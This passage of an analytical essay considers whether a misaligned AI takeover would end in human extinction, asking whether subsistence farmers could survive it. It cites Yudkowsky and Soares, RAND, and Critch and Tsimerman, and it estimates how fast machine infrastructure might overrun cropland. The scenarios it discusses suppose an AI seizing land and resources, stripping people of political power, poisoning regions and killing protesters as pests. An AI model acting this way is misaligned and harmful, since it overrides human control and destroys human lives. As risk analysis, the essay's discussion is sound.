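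"Permanent" is also a strong claim. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. If the AI broke down after 30 years, the survivors' descendants would be poor, but nothing would stop them from rebuilding.

Some critics doubt that the comparison with extinction makes sense. Benthall (2026) takes the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, then mocks the phrase and asks what could be similarly bad. One answer is permanent loss of control, but that rests on a judgment about how much control is worth. A herder in Chad who has no say in the world's direction today might not notice the change for years.

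Benthall also uses a standard formula that helps separate the dangers:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly a hazard would damage it. A family that grows its own food by hand is not very vulnerable to a power failure, but it is almost completely vulnerable to losing its land.

### Survivors whom the AI ignores

An AI in control might be indifferent to subsistence farmers. At eight people per hectare, feeding 450 million people, the middle estimate, would take about 56 million hectares, or less than 4% of the world's cropland. An AI could leave them that land without giving up much.

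Some writers expect an AI to keep people because they are useful. An article in Live Science points out that people are already building server farms, mining rare earths and expanding the power supply for AI, and asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of them. This argument holds only as long as the AI needs the work. Even then, it gives the AI no reason to keep millet farmers in Mali. The AI would need chip engineers and power workers, but most of them live in cities and would be among the first to starve in an infrastructure collapse.

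Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think arguments that an AI would preserve humanity start with the outcome people want and work backwards to a reason for it. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, they argue that an AI would have far more reasons not to preserve humanity than to preserve it. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." A Lawfare review argues that their thesis remains unproven, partly because they don't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

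If Soares is right, an AI could cause extinction without meeting RAND's first requirement, that it have extinction as an objective. RAND's researchers say that extinction would not be plausible in their three scenarios unless somebody was seeking it, but none of the three involves machines taking over the land. In the future Critch and Tsimerman describe, machines do take over the land, and solar panels replace crops. By then people have lost their political power, and pollution that is harmless to machines poisons people in some regions. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them as pests.

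Even so, the story ends with the deaths of "most remaining humans," and Critch and Tsimerman use the word "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all people. A few farming valleys could survive an event that meets that definition. Extinction would require the machines to keep spreading until they reached the last of those valleys.

How soon the machines reached the survivors would depend on how fast their infrastructure grew. Suppose it covers 1 million hectares of cropland and doubles in area every two years. It would cover all 1.57 billion hectares in about 21 years. Two years before that, half the cropland would still be growing food, and many survivors might think they had been left alone. Steep, cloudy or remote land would probably be covered last, so hill farmers would have longer than herders in sunny deserts, where solar panels produce the most power. If each doubling took ten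 years, covering all the cropland would take more than a century.

Heat from an AI's industry could harm the survivors before its machines reached them. Cotra notes that an expanding AI industry might have to adapt to warming or pollution it caused. Machines could move or use better cooling, while farmers without industry could try another crop or walk to higher ground if nobody was already farming there. Rice sets much less grain when temperatures rise above about 35°C during flowering, even if the plants look healthy until then.
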